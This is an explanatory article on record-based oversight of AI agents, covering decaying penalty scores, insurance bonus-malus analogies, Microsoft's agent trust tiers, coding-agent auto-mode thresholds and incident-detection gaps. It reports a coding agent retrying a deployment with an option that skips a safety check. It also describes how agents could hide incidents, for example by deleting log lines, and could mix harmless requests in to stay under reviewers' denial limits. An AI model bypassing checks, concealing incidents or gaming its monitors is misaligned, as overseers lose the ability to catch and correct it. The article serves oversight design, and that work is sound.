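# History-dependent oversight of AI agents and the incentive to hide incidents

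## What a history-dependent oversight rule consists of

History-dependent oversight means supervising an AI agent more or less closely depending on its record. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on somebody's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. A busy agent takes far more actions than people can check, so its overseer has to choose which ones to check. One approach is to check more of an agent's actions after recent incidents and fewer as its record clears, much as car insurers adjust premiums based on a driver's record.

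A history-dependent oversight rule directs reviewers' attention to the agents that seem to need it, and it gives an agent, or the company running it, something to lose by misbehaving. But scrutiny depends on the agent's record, which can improve either because the agent has fewer incidents or because fewer of its incidents get written down. How much an overseer should worry about unrecorded incidents depends on the details of the rule.

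### One incident, followed through the rule

An *incident* is an event in which an agent breaks a rule or causes harm, whether or not anyone notices. Anthropic describes a small incident in which a coding agent tried to deploy a new version of some software. The command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. A second model blocked the retry because it could have affected shared infrastructure. The block prevented any harm, but the agent had still broken a rule that most software teams have against switching off a safety check to get a task done.

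The second model acted as a *monitor*, meaning whatever watches the agent for incidents. A monitor can be another model, a simple program or a person. Suppose now that the team keeps a record. The monitor's report goes into it as a *flag*, and each flag adds 10 points to the agent's *penalty score*. The score halves every week, which is its *decay*. Writing S for the score and f for the number of new flags in week t:

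S(t) = ½ S(t−1) + 10 f(t)

The score sets the *oversight level*. A reviewer reads one in twenty of the agent's actions if the score is below 3 points, and half of them if it is 3 or more.

The score of an agent with a clean record rises from 0 to 10 on the day of the retry. It falls to 5 after one week and 2.5 after two, when the heavier review ends. If a second flag arrives after the first week, the score rises to 15 and the heavier review lasts three more weeks from then. For an agent that takes 200 actions a week, the heavier level means 100 reviews a week instead of 10, so a single flag adds 180 reviews over two weeks. At two minutes each, they take someone six hours. These numbers are invented, but any rule of this kind adds review work after a flag.

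### Incidents, flags and self-reports

The rule penalizes the agent for each incident entered in the record. The agent therefore receives no penalty for an incident that nobody records, and it receives the same penalty for a mistaken entry as for a correct one.

Flags can come from a monitor, from a person who notices something odd, or from the agent or its operator (the person or company that deploys it). A flag that the agent or operator raises against itself is a *self-report*. If the monitor had let the deployment through, the agent might still have written in its summary that it skipped the check. Under the simple rule above, that admission would add the same 10 points as a flag from the monitor.

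A *false flag* is a flag raised when no incident occurred. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. The documentation page *Permission modes* attributes repeated blocks mostly to the classifier lacking context about the user's infrastructure. If those blocks went into a lasting record, an agent working on an unusual but legitimate system would look worse than an equally careful agent working on a familiar one.

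Missed incidents are the opposite error, and their frequency depends heavily on the overseer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and would have let the other 116 through. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than real users.

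An incident may never reach the record even if the monitor notices it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research center GovAI, examines how AI companies watch the agents they use for their own internal work. Monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious ones, which people then examine to decide what to do. However, later filters can discard flagged transcripts before a person reviews them. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the sort of harm a misaligned model might do. It publishes how often the monitors catch these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the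 obvious cases.

The missing figures matter because incidents can be lost at each step. Suppose that monitors cover 90% of an agent's activity and raise an alarm on 90% of the incidents they see. If filters keep 80% of those alarms and reviewers uphold 90% of what reaches them, the record contains about 58% of all incidents, even though the monitors catch 90% of those they see. GovAI asks companies to publish figures for each step, along with the delay between an attack and its detection. The delay matters because the agent stays at the lighter oversight level until the flag arrives.

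An overseer who loosens the filters to discard fewer alarms will generally get more false ones. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can either overwhelm the people who receive the alarms or miss critical failures.

### The bonus-malus idea

A *bonus-malus system* is an insurance scheme that lowers the premium after claim-free periods and raises it after claims. The smallest version has two levels. Drivers pay 500 euros a year on the good level and 700 on the bad level. A driver who makes a claim this year is on the bad level next year, and any other driver is on the good level. A claim therefore adds 200 euros to next year's premium, whichever level the driver is on now.

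An overseer can set an agent's review rate each week by whether the agent was flagged the week before. For example, it could review half of the agent's actions in the week after a flag and one in twenty otherwise. To give the rule a longer memory, the overseer could require four weeks in a row without a flag before lowering the rate, so that one flag leads to four weeks of heavy review instead of one. Over time, a careless agent will spend a larger share of its weeks under heavy review than a careful one, and a longer memory can widen that gap. But it also gives the agent a stronger incentive to hide incidents, because each flag leads to more review.

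An insurer usually learns of a small accident from the driver's claim, so a driver who pays for a dent out of pocket keeps the lower premium. The analogy is imperfect because the overseer of an AI agent often has a monitor as well as the agent's self-reports.

### Microsoft's trust tiers

Microsoft has published a detailed design of this kind. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) launched a set of open-source tools for controlling agents while they run. One component, AgentMesh, keeps a trust score for each agent from 0 to 1,000, where, unlike in a penalty score, higher is better. A new agent starts at 500, according to the draft specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026). The table gives the specification's score bands, with examples from Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* of what each tier may do.

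| Tier | Score | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900–1,000 | Full access, including live deployments and delegation to other agents |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Write access and sensitive data |
| Standard | 500–699 | Read access and non-sensitive writes |
| Probationary | 300–499 | Read-only, with all actions logged |
| Untrusted | 0–299 | Blocked or confined to a sandbox |

By default, a score below 400 triggers warnings and closer monitoring, and an agent whose score falls below 300 automatically loses its credentials. A new agent starts at the lowest score in the standard tier, so losing a single point puts it on probation. The calibration guide recommends a higher starting score of 600 for a registered agent with a verified human sponsor.

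The score has five components: policy compliance and security (25% each), output quality (20%), and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents (15% each). Each new signal about the agent's conduct ranges from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) and moves the relevant component a tenth of the way toward that value. If compliance stands at 0.8 and the agent violates a policy, compliance drops to 0.72 and the total score falls by 20 points. The violation's effect halves after about seven more signals, so it fades quite quickly if the agent keeps working.

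The specification requires an agent's trust score to decay when no positive signals arrive, by default at 2 points an hour and never below 100. An agent that starts at 500 and does nothing falls to 300 after 100 hours and then crosses the revocation threshold without having had an incident. Microsoft calls this decay a critical feature in a post about the toolkit. Decay has the opposite effect on a penalty score, where a quiet agent gradually earns lighter scrutiny. Under Microsoft's score, an agent cannot improve its standing by declining work, but it could do so with a run of easy successes, since each positive signal adds 5 points by default and restarts the decay timer.

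Microsoft's documents differ on the details. In the calibration guide, decay begins only after seven idle days and then removes 2 points a day, with floors so that scheduled downtime does not lock an agent out. The toolkit's version for the Rust programming language, *agentmesh 3.2.2*, multiplies the score by 0.95 every hour by default, so an untouched score falls from 500 to 300 in about ten hours. It also adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 50 for a failure. A tutorial, Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, extends probation down to 200 but keeps the revocation threshold at 300, so an agent at 250 would be both on probation and revoked. Anyone adopting the toolkit would need to check which rule the installed version applies.

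The calibration guide comes closest to a bonus-malus rule. After a policy violation, an agent's score recovers by 10 points for each day of clean conduct. The guide also requires higher scores for higher-stakes actions. In its cautious setting, an agent needs 300 points to read data and 800 to deploy software. This addresses a weakness of relying on the record alone, which is that a clean record doesn't change how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, or what the agent's design enables it to do. Partnership on AI argues that the need for monitoring depends on these three factors.

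The software also keeps a record that covers a much shorter period than the score does. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a companion specification, has the software quarantine an agent after 20 failed tool calls in a row, 10 attempts to use a capability it lacks, or more than 100 calls in a minute. The quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes, and the counts of consecutive failures and denied capabilities reset to zero.

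### Coding agents that hand over to a person

Two widely used coding agents have short-memory rules of this kind. Anthropic explains that in one of them, Claude Code, auto mode pauses when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the user must then approve actions again. The user cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question, so the heavier oversight may last for only one decision. In an automated run with no one to ask, the blocked action does not go ahead, but the agent keeps working.

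This hand-over may not increase scrutiny. In Anthropic's own experiment, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. But the testers had no warning before the dangerous command appeared, whereas a user who has just seen three blocks has some reason to read the next prompt carefully.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar rule. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that decides on requests to go beyond the limits of the sandbox. Three denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's current turn, meaning its work on the user's latest instruction. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Denials do not carry over from one turn to the next.

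OpenAI says the rule stops Codex to make it less likely that Codex will try to game the reviewer. A single denial is often harmless, and in the company's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases. Repeated denials look more like an agent searching for a version of the same request that will be approved. An agent could still stay under both limits by mixing enough harmless requests in with the doubtful ones.

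### What the rule is for

Overseers may want such a rule to help predict incidents. If some agents are persistently less careful than others, or work in settings where more goes wrong, past flags help show where the next incident is likely. This works even if the agent does not know about the rule and would not change its behavior if it did.

The rule can also give an agent or its operator a reason to behave, because a flag leads to more scrutiny later. This deters only if someone who can influence the agent's conduct knows about the rule and wants to avoid the extra scrutiny. Even if all agents were equally careful, so that their records predicted nothing, the threat of closer review could still make each one more careful.

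Anyone who minds being flagged can respond in several ways, only some of which make the work safer. *Care* is effort that makes incidents rarer, such as fixing whatever caused the deployment check to fail. *Avoidance* is changing or declining work to prevent a flag without making the work safer, such as leaving every deployment that might fail a check to someone else. *Hiding* is keeping an incident that has happened out of the record, for example by deploying without the check and then deleting the log line that shows it.

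## How a decaying penalty score sorts agents over time

How well a penalty score separates careless agents from careful ones depends on how much each flag raises an agent's oversight level and how long that level takes to come down.

### A three-level ladder

Suppose an overseer can apply light, medium or heavy oversight. A week with a flag moves the agent up one level, and a clean week moves it down one. An agent under heavy oversight stays there after a flag, and an agent under light oversight stays there after a clean week. Assume for now that every incident produces a flag, that there are no false flags, and that the agent has the same chance q of a flag every week.

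The agent's level next week depends only on its level this week and whether it gets a flag. A process like this, in which the past affects the future only through the current state, is a *Markov chain*. The long-run share of time the agent spends in each state is the chain's *stationary distribution*.

For the ladder, these shares follow from a simple balance. Over a long period, the agent must step up from light to medium as often as it steps down from medium to light. It steps up in a share q of its light weeks and down in a share 1 − q of its medium weeks, so:

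light × q = medium × (1 − q)

The medium share is therefore r times the light share, where r = q/(1 − q). By the same reasoning, the heavy share is r times the medium share, so the light, medium and heavy shares are in the proportions 1, r and r².

A careful agent that gets a flag in 5% of weeks spends 94.8% of its weeks under light review, 5.0% under medium and 0.3% under heavy. For a careless agent that gets a flag in 20% of weeks, r is 0.25 and the shares are 76.2%, 19.0% and 4.8%. The careless agent is under heavy review about 18 times as often, but it still spends about three-quarters of its weeks under light review.

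This happens because one clean week cancels a flag. An agent drifts toward heavy review only if it gets flags in more than half of its weeks. If each flag moved the agent up h levels instead of one, the threshold would be a flag rate of 1/(1 + h).

Car insurers have the same problem. Lemaire and Zi (1994), in *A Comparative Analysis of 30 Bonus-Malus Systems*, note that when drivers average one claim in ten years, an insurer would have to move them up nine levels per claim to keep them spread evenly. They think customers would not accept such a penalty, so most drivers cluster in the cheapest levels. An overseer of AI agents may be freer to impose one. On a tall ladder with a nine-level penalty, the careful agent would move down half a level a week on average, and the careless one would move up a full level.

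### Bigger jumps and longer waits

With only three levels, the overseer could send an agent straight to heavy review after any flag. The share of weeks an agent spends under heavy review then equals its flag rate, so the careless agent spends 20% of its weeks under heavy review, 16% under medium and 64% under light.

Another option is to keep the one-level penalty but make the agent wait longer before it moves down. *Optimal relativities in a modified Bonus-Malus system with long memory transition rules* (2021) studies insurance ladders of this kind. In one example, a driver moves down only after the third clean year following a claim, then one level for each further clean year. What happens next therefore depends on both the driver's level and how long the driver has waited. The usual solution is to split each level into several states, such as "medium, still waiting" and "medium, ready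 to move down". An eight-level ladder with one extra year of waiting becomes a Markov chain with 14 states.

The table compares three rules for the two agents. The last column assumes that 80% of all agents are careful and 20% are careless.

| Rule | Careful agent: light / medium / heavy | Careless agent: light / medium / heavy | Share of heavy weeks spent on careless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level up, one level down | 94.8% / 5.0% / 0.3% | 76.2% / 19.0% / 4.8% | 82% |
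| Any flag leads to heavy review | 90.3% / 4.8% / 5.0% | 64.0% / 16.0% / 20.0% | 50% |
| One level up, two clean weeks before the first step down | 89.8% / 9.2% / 1.0% | 58.7% / 26.4% / 14.9% | 79% |

Putting an agent under heavy review after any flag catches the careless agent more often, but it also puts a careful agent there for a single slip. Careful agents are four times as numerous, so they take up half of the weeks of heavy review. The longer wait requires repeated flags before heavy review begins. It puts the careless agent under heavy review almost as often, but cuts the careful agent's time there to a fifth.

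Kenya and Brazil had insurance systems close to the first two rules. In Kenya, any claim sent a driver to the most expensive level, while in Brazil each claim moved a driver up one level. Lemaire and Zi simulated drivers who averaged one claim in ten years. If such a driver's claim rate rose by 10%, the long-run average premium would rise by about 2.4% in Kenya and 0.1% in Brazil. A system that fully reflected the driver's risk would raise the premium by 10%.

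Harsher rules also leave fewer drivers in the best level. Payandeh Najafabadi and Sakizadeh (2018), in *Designing an Optimal Bonus-Malus System Using the Number of Reported Claims*, calculated that 81.9% of drivers would be in the best level under Brazil's rule, 69.9% under Hong Kong's, which set drivers back three levels per claim, and 48.6% under Kenya's.

### How strict each level should be

An insurer also has to decide what to charge at each level. Norberg (1976), in *A credibility theory for automobile bonus systems*, showed that any set of rules for moving between levels has a best premium scale, meaning the one with the smallest average squared gap between a driver's premium and expected claims in the long run. The best premium at each level is the expected claim rate of the drivers at that level (Asmussen, 2014, *Modeling and Performance of Bonus-Malus Systems*).

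The same calculation works for agents. On the one-step ladder, careful agents at the medium level make up 80% × 5.0% = 4.0% of all agent-weeks, and careless ones make up 20% × 19.0% = 3.8%. Agents at that level are therefore 51% careful and 49% careless. Their expected flag rate is 12.3%, compared with 7.5% at the light level and 17.3% at the heavy level.

If review were proportional to expected flags, heavy review would be only about 2.3 times as intensive as light review. In the opening example of a coding agent, the reviewer read ten times as many actions at the heavy level. Prediction alone would not justify that tenfold difference, but deterrence or a steep rise in the harm a missed incident could do might.

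The expected flag rate does not necessarily rise at every step of a ladder. Ágoston and Papp (2025), in *Stationary probabilities and the monotone likelihood ratio in bonus-malus systems*, proved that it does rise at every step in car insurance systems where a clean period moves a driver one level toward the cheapest premium, a period with a claim moves the driver back a fixed number of levels, and further claims in that period have no effect. Under these conditions, the share of riskier drivers grows with each worse level.

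The paper also gives a counterexample in which the number of claims matters. One group of drivers has more claims overall but fewer years with two claims. From the worst level to the best, the calculated premiums are 331.7, 325, 326 and 315.9, so the second-best level costs slightly more than the second-worst. An overseer could see the same pattern if some agents have frequent single flags while others have rare bursts of flags.

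Even with the best choice of strictness, three levels contain little information. Without any record, the overseer's best guess for every agent is the average flag rate of 8%. The one-step ladder reduces the mean squared error of that guess by only about 7%. Sending every flag to the top reduces it by 9%, or by 14% with the longer wait added.

The overseer could instead use each agent's full history. *Designing a Bonus-Malus system reflecting the claim size* (Oh, Kim and Ahn, 2020) describes a bonus-malus ladder as an approximation to the estimate an insurer would make from all past claims. That estimate combines the driver's own average with the population average and gives the driver's average more weight as the record gets longer. In Asmussen's example population, which averages one claim per driver every ten years, the two averages should get equal weight after ten years.

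A driver's level can still help predict claims when the full history is missing. Arató and Martinek (2012), in *Estimation of Claim Numbers in Automobile Insurance*, simulated drivers who had spent 15 years in the Belgian, Brazilian or Hungarian system before an insurer began recording their claims. At first, the average claim rate of a driver's level predicted future claims better than the driver's own short record with that insurer. The driver's record eventually became the better predictor, but this took longer in systems with more levels.

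### Scores that fade gradually

A numerical score can hold more information than three levels. Suppose each flag adds one point and the previous score is multiplied by a number a between 0 and 1 every week:

S′ = aS + flag

Here "flag" is 1 if the agent gets a flag that week and 0 otherwise. In the long run, the average score stops changing, so it equals a times itself plus q, which gives an average of q/(1 − a). The same reasoning gives a variance of q(1 − q)/(1 − a²), which measures how much the score moves around its average. The half-life of a flag's effect is ln(½)/ln(a) weeks.

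The coding agent's score in the opening example halved every week, so a was 0.5. The table compares a = 0.5 with a = 0.9, again using one point per flag.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 1 week | 6.6 weeks |
| Careful agent: average score (standard deviation) | 0.10 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Careless agent: average score (standard deviation) | 0.40 (0.46) | 2.00 (0.92) |
| Reduction in squared prediction error | 13% | 49% |

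The last row uses the best straight-line prediction of an agent's flag rate from its settled score. The longer memory multiplies the gap between the averages by five but only doubles the standard deviations. A careless agent often has a near-zero score after a few lucky weeks when a = 0.5, but much less often when a = 0.9.

A longer memory also raises everyone's score, so the overseer has to raise the thresholds. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, avoids this by multiplying the old trust score by ρ and the new evidence by 1 − ρ. Changing ρ changes how long the memory lasts without changing the scale of the score. Each component of Microsoft's trust score works the same way.

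Some designs make trust harder to regain than to lose. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that authorizes agents' use of tools and gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. An anomaly removes 30% of the score, while a normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Anomalies include requests the system denies and completed actions the host software labels anomalous. An agent that starts at the default score of 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one anomaly, 0.39 after two in a row and 0.27 after three. It loses permission to write data after the second and all its permissions after the third.

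The gap to full trust halves after about 69 normal outcomes. An agent needs 79 normal outcomes to raise its trust score from 0.56 to 0.8, so one that makes 200 tool calls a week could do this in under three days. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings and found that the system shut agents out after one to ten anomalies. The legitimate request in each trial still went through.

If nobody readmits agents that lose all their permissions, bad luck will eventually shut out even a careful agent. The rule then sorts agents by how long they last before being shut out, and there is no lasting mix of oversight levels to calculate.

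### Light review catches less

The calculations so far assume that every incident produces a flag. But the overseer usually misses more incidents under light review, which is where agents spend most of their time.

Consider an agent with an incident in 20% of weeks. Suppose the overseer detects an incident with a chance of 0.2 under light review, 0.5 under medium and 0.9 under heavy. The agent's weekly chance of a flag is then 4%, 10% or 18%, depending on its level. The balance between levels becomes:

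light × 0.04 = medium × 0.90

medium × 0.10 = heavy × 0.82

The agent spends 95.3% of its weeks under light review, 4.2% under medium and 0.5% under heavy. It gets a flag in about 4.3% of weeks. Its record looks slightly better than that of an agent that has incidents in 5% of weeks and whose overseer detects them all.

A careful agent under the same imperfect review would get a flag in about 1% of weeks, so the overseer could still tell it apart from the careless agent. But this would take longer, because the careless agent would average only about two flags a year and the careful one about one every two years. If 20% of agents are careless, they account for 19.4% of the weeks under light review, so being under light review would be almost no evidence that an agent is careful.

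The rule can also make flags cluster when incidents do not, because closer review after one flag raises the chance of detecting the next incident. An overseer who sees several flags in a row might conclude that the agent has become worse, even though its incident rate has not changed.

An overseer who knows the detection rate at each level of review can correct for this. If light review has a 0.2 chance of detecting an incident and produces flags in 4% of weeks, that implies incidents in 20% of those weeks. The overseer could estimate the detection chance by planting test incidents among the actions of agents under light review. Testing the monitor under heavy review would overestimate it.

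The ladder's mathematics still works when the flag rate differs by level. *On the Convergence Rate of Bonus-Malus Systems* (Bonsdorff, 1992) makes this point about drivers who leave small claims unreported to protect their bonus. Hidden incidents would similarly distort an agent's shares.

### If the model changes before the record settles

The long-run shares describe an agent that stays the same, but operators replace models, rewrite their instructions and give them new tools. Any of these changes could affect how often incidents occur, so the long run may never arrive.

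Whether this matters depends on how quickly the rule settles. The usual measure for a Markov chain is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, which is the factor by which the distance from the long-run shares eventually shrinks each period. With full detection, this factor is √(q(1 − q)) on the three-level ladder, or 0.22 for the careful agent and 0.40 for the careless one.

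The ladder therefore settles within weeks. A careless agent that starts under light review has a 76.8% chance of being there after three weeks, a 19.2% chance of being under medium review and a 4.0% chance of being under heavy review, all within one percentage point of their long-run values. The rule that sends every flag to the top settles completely after two weeks, because the level depends only on the last two weeks.

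Insurance systems often take much longer. Bonsdorff calculated that a new driver with 0.12 expected claims a year would take 16 years to come close to the long-run shares in Finland, 23 in the Netherlands and 39 in Switzerland. A driver who started in the most expensive Swiss class would need 61 years. An overseer who updates an agent's level weekly could make 39 updates in nine months, but the operator may not keep the model that long.

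Bonsdorff warns that settling quickly can be a sign that a system treats bad drivers too mildly. The three-level ladder settles quickly partly because flags stop counting so soon.

The average gap between a decaying score and its long-run value is multiplied by a each week. Suppose an operator replaces each model after 26 weeks and starts the new one with a score of zero. Over that period, the score averages 96% of its long-run value if a is 0.5, 68% if a is 0.9 and only 12% if a is 0.99. The objection is therefore weak when the score has a short memory but strong when the memory is very long.

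A score that hasn't settled can still separate agents of the same age, because careless ones collect flags faster. But it can mislead an overseer who compares agents of different ages. With a = 0.99, a careless agent averages 4.6 points after 26 weeks, while a careful agent that has run for many years averages 5.0. An overseer who used a single threshold for both would treat the careful agent as the greater risk.

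Actuaries have developed ways to judge bonus systems by more than their long-run results. Borgan, Hoem and Norberg (1981), in *A nonasymptotic criterion for the evaluation of automobile bonus systems*, proposed measuring a system's errors over a chosen set of insurance periods. Asmussen averages the levels that drivers occupy during their actual time with an insurer. In tests with average stays of roughly 7 and 13 years, safe drivers overpaid and risky drivers underpaid by more than in the long-run calculations, because the insurer had less time to learn about them.

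The correction was fairly small for Ireland's simple six-level system but larger for Italy's and Germany's. In Germany, new drivers started at level 26 of 29 and needed at least 25 years to reach the best level. For short-lived agents, the starting level can matter more than the rules for moving between levels.

A long memory helps the overseer recognize a stable agent, but it also delays the warning if an agent changes. Suppose a careful agent becomes careless after an update. Its average score covers half the distance to its new long-run value in 6.6 weeks with a = 0.9, but takes 69 weeks with a = 0.99. Whether the new version should inherit the old record is a separate question.

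*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes two safeguards in case an agent changes after earning a good rating. The rating decays exponentially until someone retests the agent, and random audits can demote the agent immediately. The chance of an audit grows with the time since the last one, and it grows faster for agents in higher tiers. Exponential decay is steepest at the start, although the paper describes it as slow at first and faster later.

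### How AI agents adjust their own checking

In the examples above, an overseer sets the rules in advance. AI agents can also change how closely they check one another without such rules. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in a June 2026 experiment using a cooperative escape-room game.

Four agents each know the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if one of them submits a password made up of all four correct answers. An agent can pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a scripted partner whose reliability Chen controls.

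Chen compared agents that kept a summary of earlier games with agents that started each game without memory. This separates trust based on a partner's record from a model's general tendency to check. The table gives the average number of checks per game, using only games in which the scripted partner was right.

| Model | No memory | Partner always reliable | Partner wrong in the first game only |
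|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. GPT-5.4 mini checked somewhat less, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant.

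An early failure made most of the models check more than they did with a partner that was always reliable, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost the same number of checks in both conditions. When the partner failed in games four and five after three good games, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 per game and Claude Opus 4.6's to 2.51.

The models also directed their extra checks differently. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the scripted partner's puzzle, compared with 7% without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models did not single out the partner after one failure, so they also checked teammates with no failures.

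Checking eased as the partner rebuilt a good record, but trust took longer to recover than it had taken to form. The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle after failures in games one and two, but only 24% after failures in games one and five. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%.

A decaying score would rank these two histories the other way around. With a = 0.9 per game, the partner's score after game 11 would be 0.74 for the early pair of failures and 0.88 for the widely spaced pair, which includes a more recent failure. The three-level ladder would react more strongly to two failures in a row but return to light review after two clean games. Neither rule reproduces the lasting suspicion that Chen observed. An overseer who wants an AI monitor to follow a particular decay rule would do better to calculate the score separately than to rely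 on the monitor's impression of the record.

More checking did not bring better results in this game. Across the conditions with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.61 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.87 and survived 84% of the time. Almost all of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. But the game penalizes delay heavily and the models differ in other ways, so these results do not show that lighter oversight is generally safer.

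Chen ran only five sequences of games per model with the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. The partner followed a script, so it could not become more careful or conceal its errors in response to checks.

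## How scrutiny that follows the record deters violations

Economists have studied how scrutiny based on past records deters rule-breaking, mainly among taxpayers and factories. They usually write about *violations*, meaning rule-breaking that a person or firm could have avoided at some cost.

### The one-period rule

The simplest theory looks at one period at a time. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, states the rule, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker: the expected punishment must exceed the expected benefit. If p is the chance of detection, F the penalty and c the amount a firm saves by violating, the threat works when:

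p × F > c

Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period. An inspector visits in half of all periods and fines the firm 300 for a violation. The expected fine is 150, so a firm that thinks only about the current period will violate. To prevent this, the regulator would have to inspect in more than two-thirds of periods or raise the fine above 400.

A regulator may be unable to inspect more often or impose larger fines. Inspections cost money, and many US states cap fines for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*). An overseer of AI agents faces similar limits if reviewers are scarce and extra review is the main penalty available.

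### Harrington's two groups

A regulator can deter more violations with the same fines if a violation affects how it treats the violator later. Landsberger and Meilijson (1982) studied this for income tax in *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system*. In their two-period model, the chance of an audit depends on whether the tax authority has caught the taxpayer before. A taxpayer who is caught therefore pays a fine and has less freedom to cheat later.

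In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington extended the idea to firms that face inspections indefinitely. His model has a light group and a strict group. Firms that an inspector catches violating in the light group move to the strict one, and firms that pass an inspection in the strict group have a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan used these numbers in a laboratory test of the model:

| | Light group | Strict group |
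|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation the inspector finds | 50 | 300 |
| What can follow an inspection | A violator moves to the strict group | A compliant firm has a 90% chance of returning to the light group |

Compliance again costs 200 per period in either group. The firm gives next period's costs 0.9 times the weight of this period's.

Consider a firm that violates in the light group and complies in the strict group. Let L and S be its total expected costs from now on, starting in the light or the strict group:

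L = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 L + 0.2 S)

S = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45 L + 0.55 S)

The 10 is the expected fine in the light group, 20% of 50. The 0.45 is the chance that an inspector visits a compliant firm in the strict group and releases it. Solving the equations gives L ≈ 599 and S ≈ 877, so the firm would pay up to 277 to be in the light group.

In the strict group, complying costs the firm 50 more than the expected fine of 150, so the fine alone would not make it comply. But complying also gives the firm a 45% chance of release next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. This is more than the extra 50, so the firm complies.

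The firm spends about 69% of periods in the light group and 31% in the strict group, and it complies only in the strict group. If the regulator kept all firms in the same group forever, whether light or strict, this firm would never comply. Economists call the extra compliance gained by moving firms between groups *enforcement leverage*.

Leverage depends on how easily a firm can leave the strict group. If the chance of release after a clean inspection is 10% instead of 90%, complying in the strict group improves the firm's prospects by only about 26, which is less than the extra 50 it costs, so the firm violates in both groups. A record that takes too long to clear can therefore weaken the incentive for agents already under heavy review to behave well.

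With the higher release chance, firms whose compliance costs are below 10 always comply, and firms whose costs are above about 350 never do. Those in between violate in the light group, which inspectors check least, and comply in the strict one, so Harrington's scheme gets them to comply some of the time.

In this model, inspections cost the firm nothing, but heavy review may burden an AI agent or its operator because work has to wait for approval. Suppose heavy review costs 30 per period and avoiding a violation costs 20. The expected fine in the light group is only 10, too low to deter violations. But a violation also brings a 20% chance of entering the strict group, where a compliant agent stays for a little over two periods on average. This adds about 10.7 to the expected cost of a violation, for a total of about 20.7, so avoiding one is worthwhile even under light review. The prospect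 of heavy review can therefore keep agents careful under light review, but only if heavy review is burdensome enough compared with the cost of care.

People respond to these incentives less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students choose whether to comply, for small amounts of money. In the example above, the model predicts violations 100% of the time in the light group and never in the strict group. The students violated in 89% of their decisions in the light group and 37% in the strict group. When the chance of release from the strict group was lower, violations there rose to 49%, although the model predicts 100%. The students made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more, so the theory predicts the direction in which behavior changes better than the exact thresholds at which it changes.

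Harrington wanted to explain why many firms comply even though regulators rarely pursue violations and penalties are small. Firms may fear being moved into a group that faces stricter enforcement. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that an agency may also tolerate violations in some settings in return for better compliance in others. Both explanations are consistent with high compliance, so it helps to look at how firms react when enforcement changes.

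### Evidence from air-pollution enforcement

In 2011, a closed valve that should have been open caused a pipeline leak at a large oil refinery in Texas. The refinery had previously had only minor violations, but regulators now made it a "high priority violator". When it had another small release in 2012, they doubled the fine. The refinery returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

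Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies put each plant in one of three statuses. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used this system to estimate the value of enforcement based on a plant's record. The table gives quarterly averages for 2007 to 2013.

| Status | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of investing in pollution control |
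|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In compliance | 8.6% | $35 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 27.2% | $637 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 42.8% | $8,268 | 17.5% |

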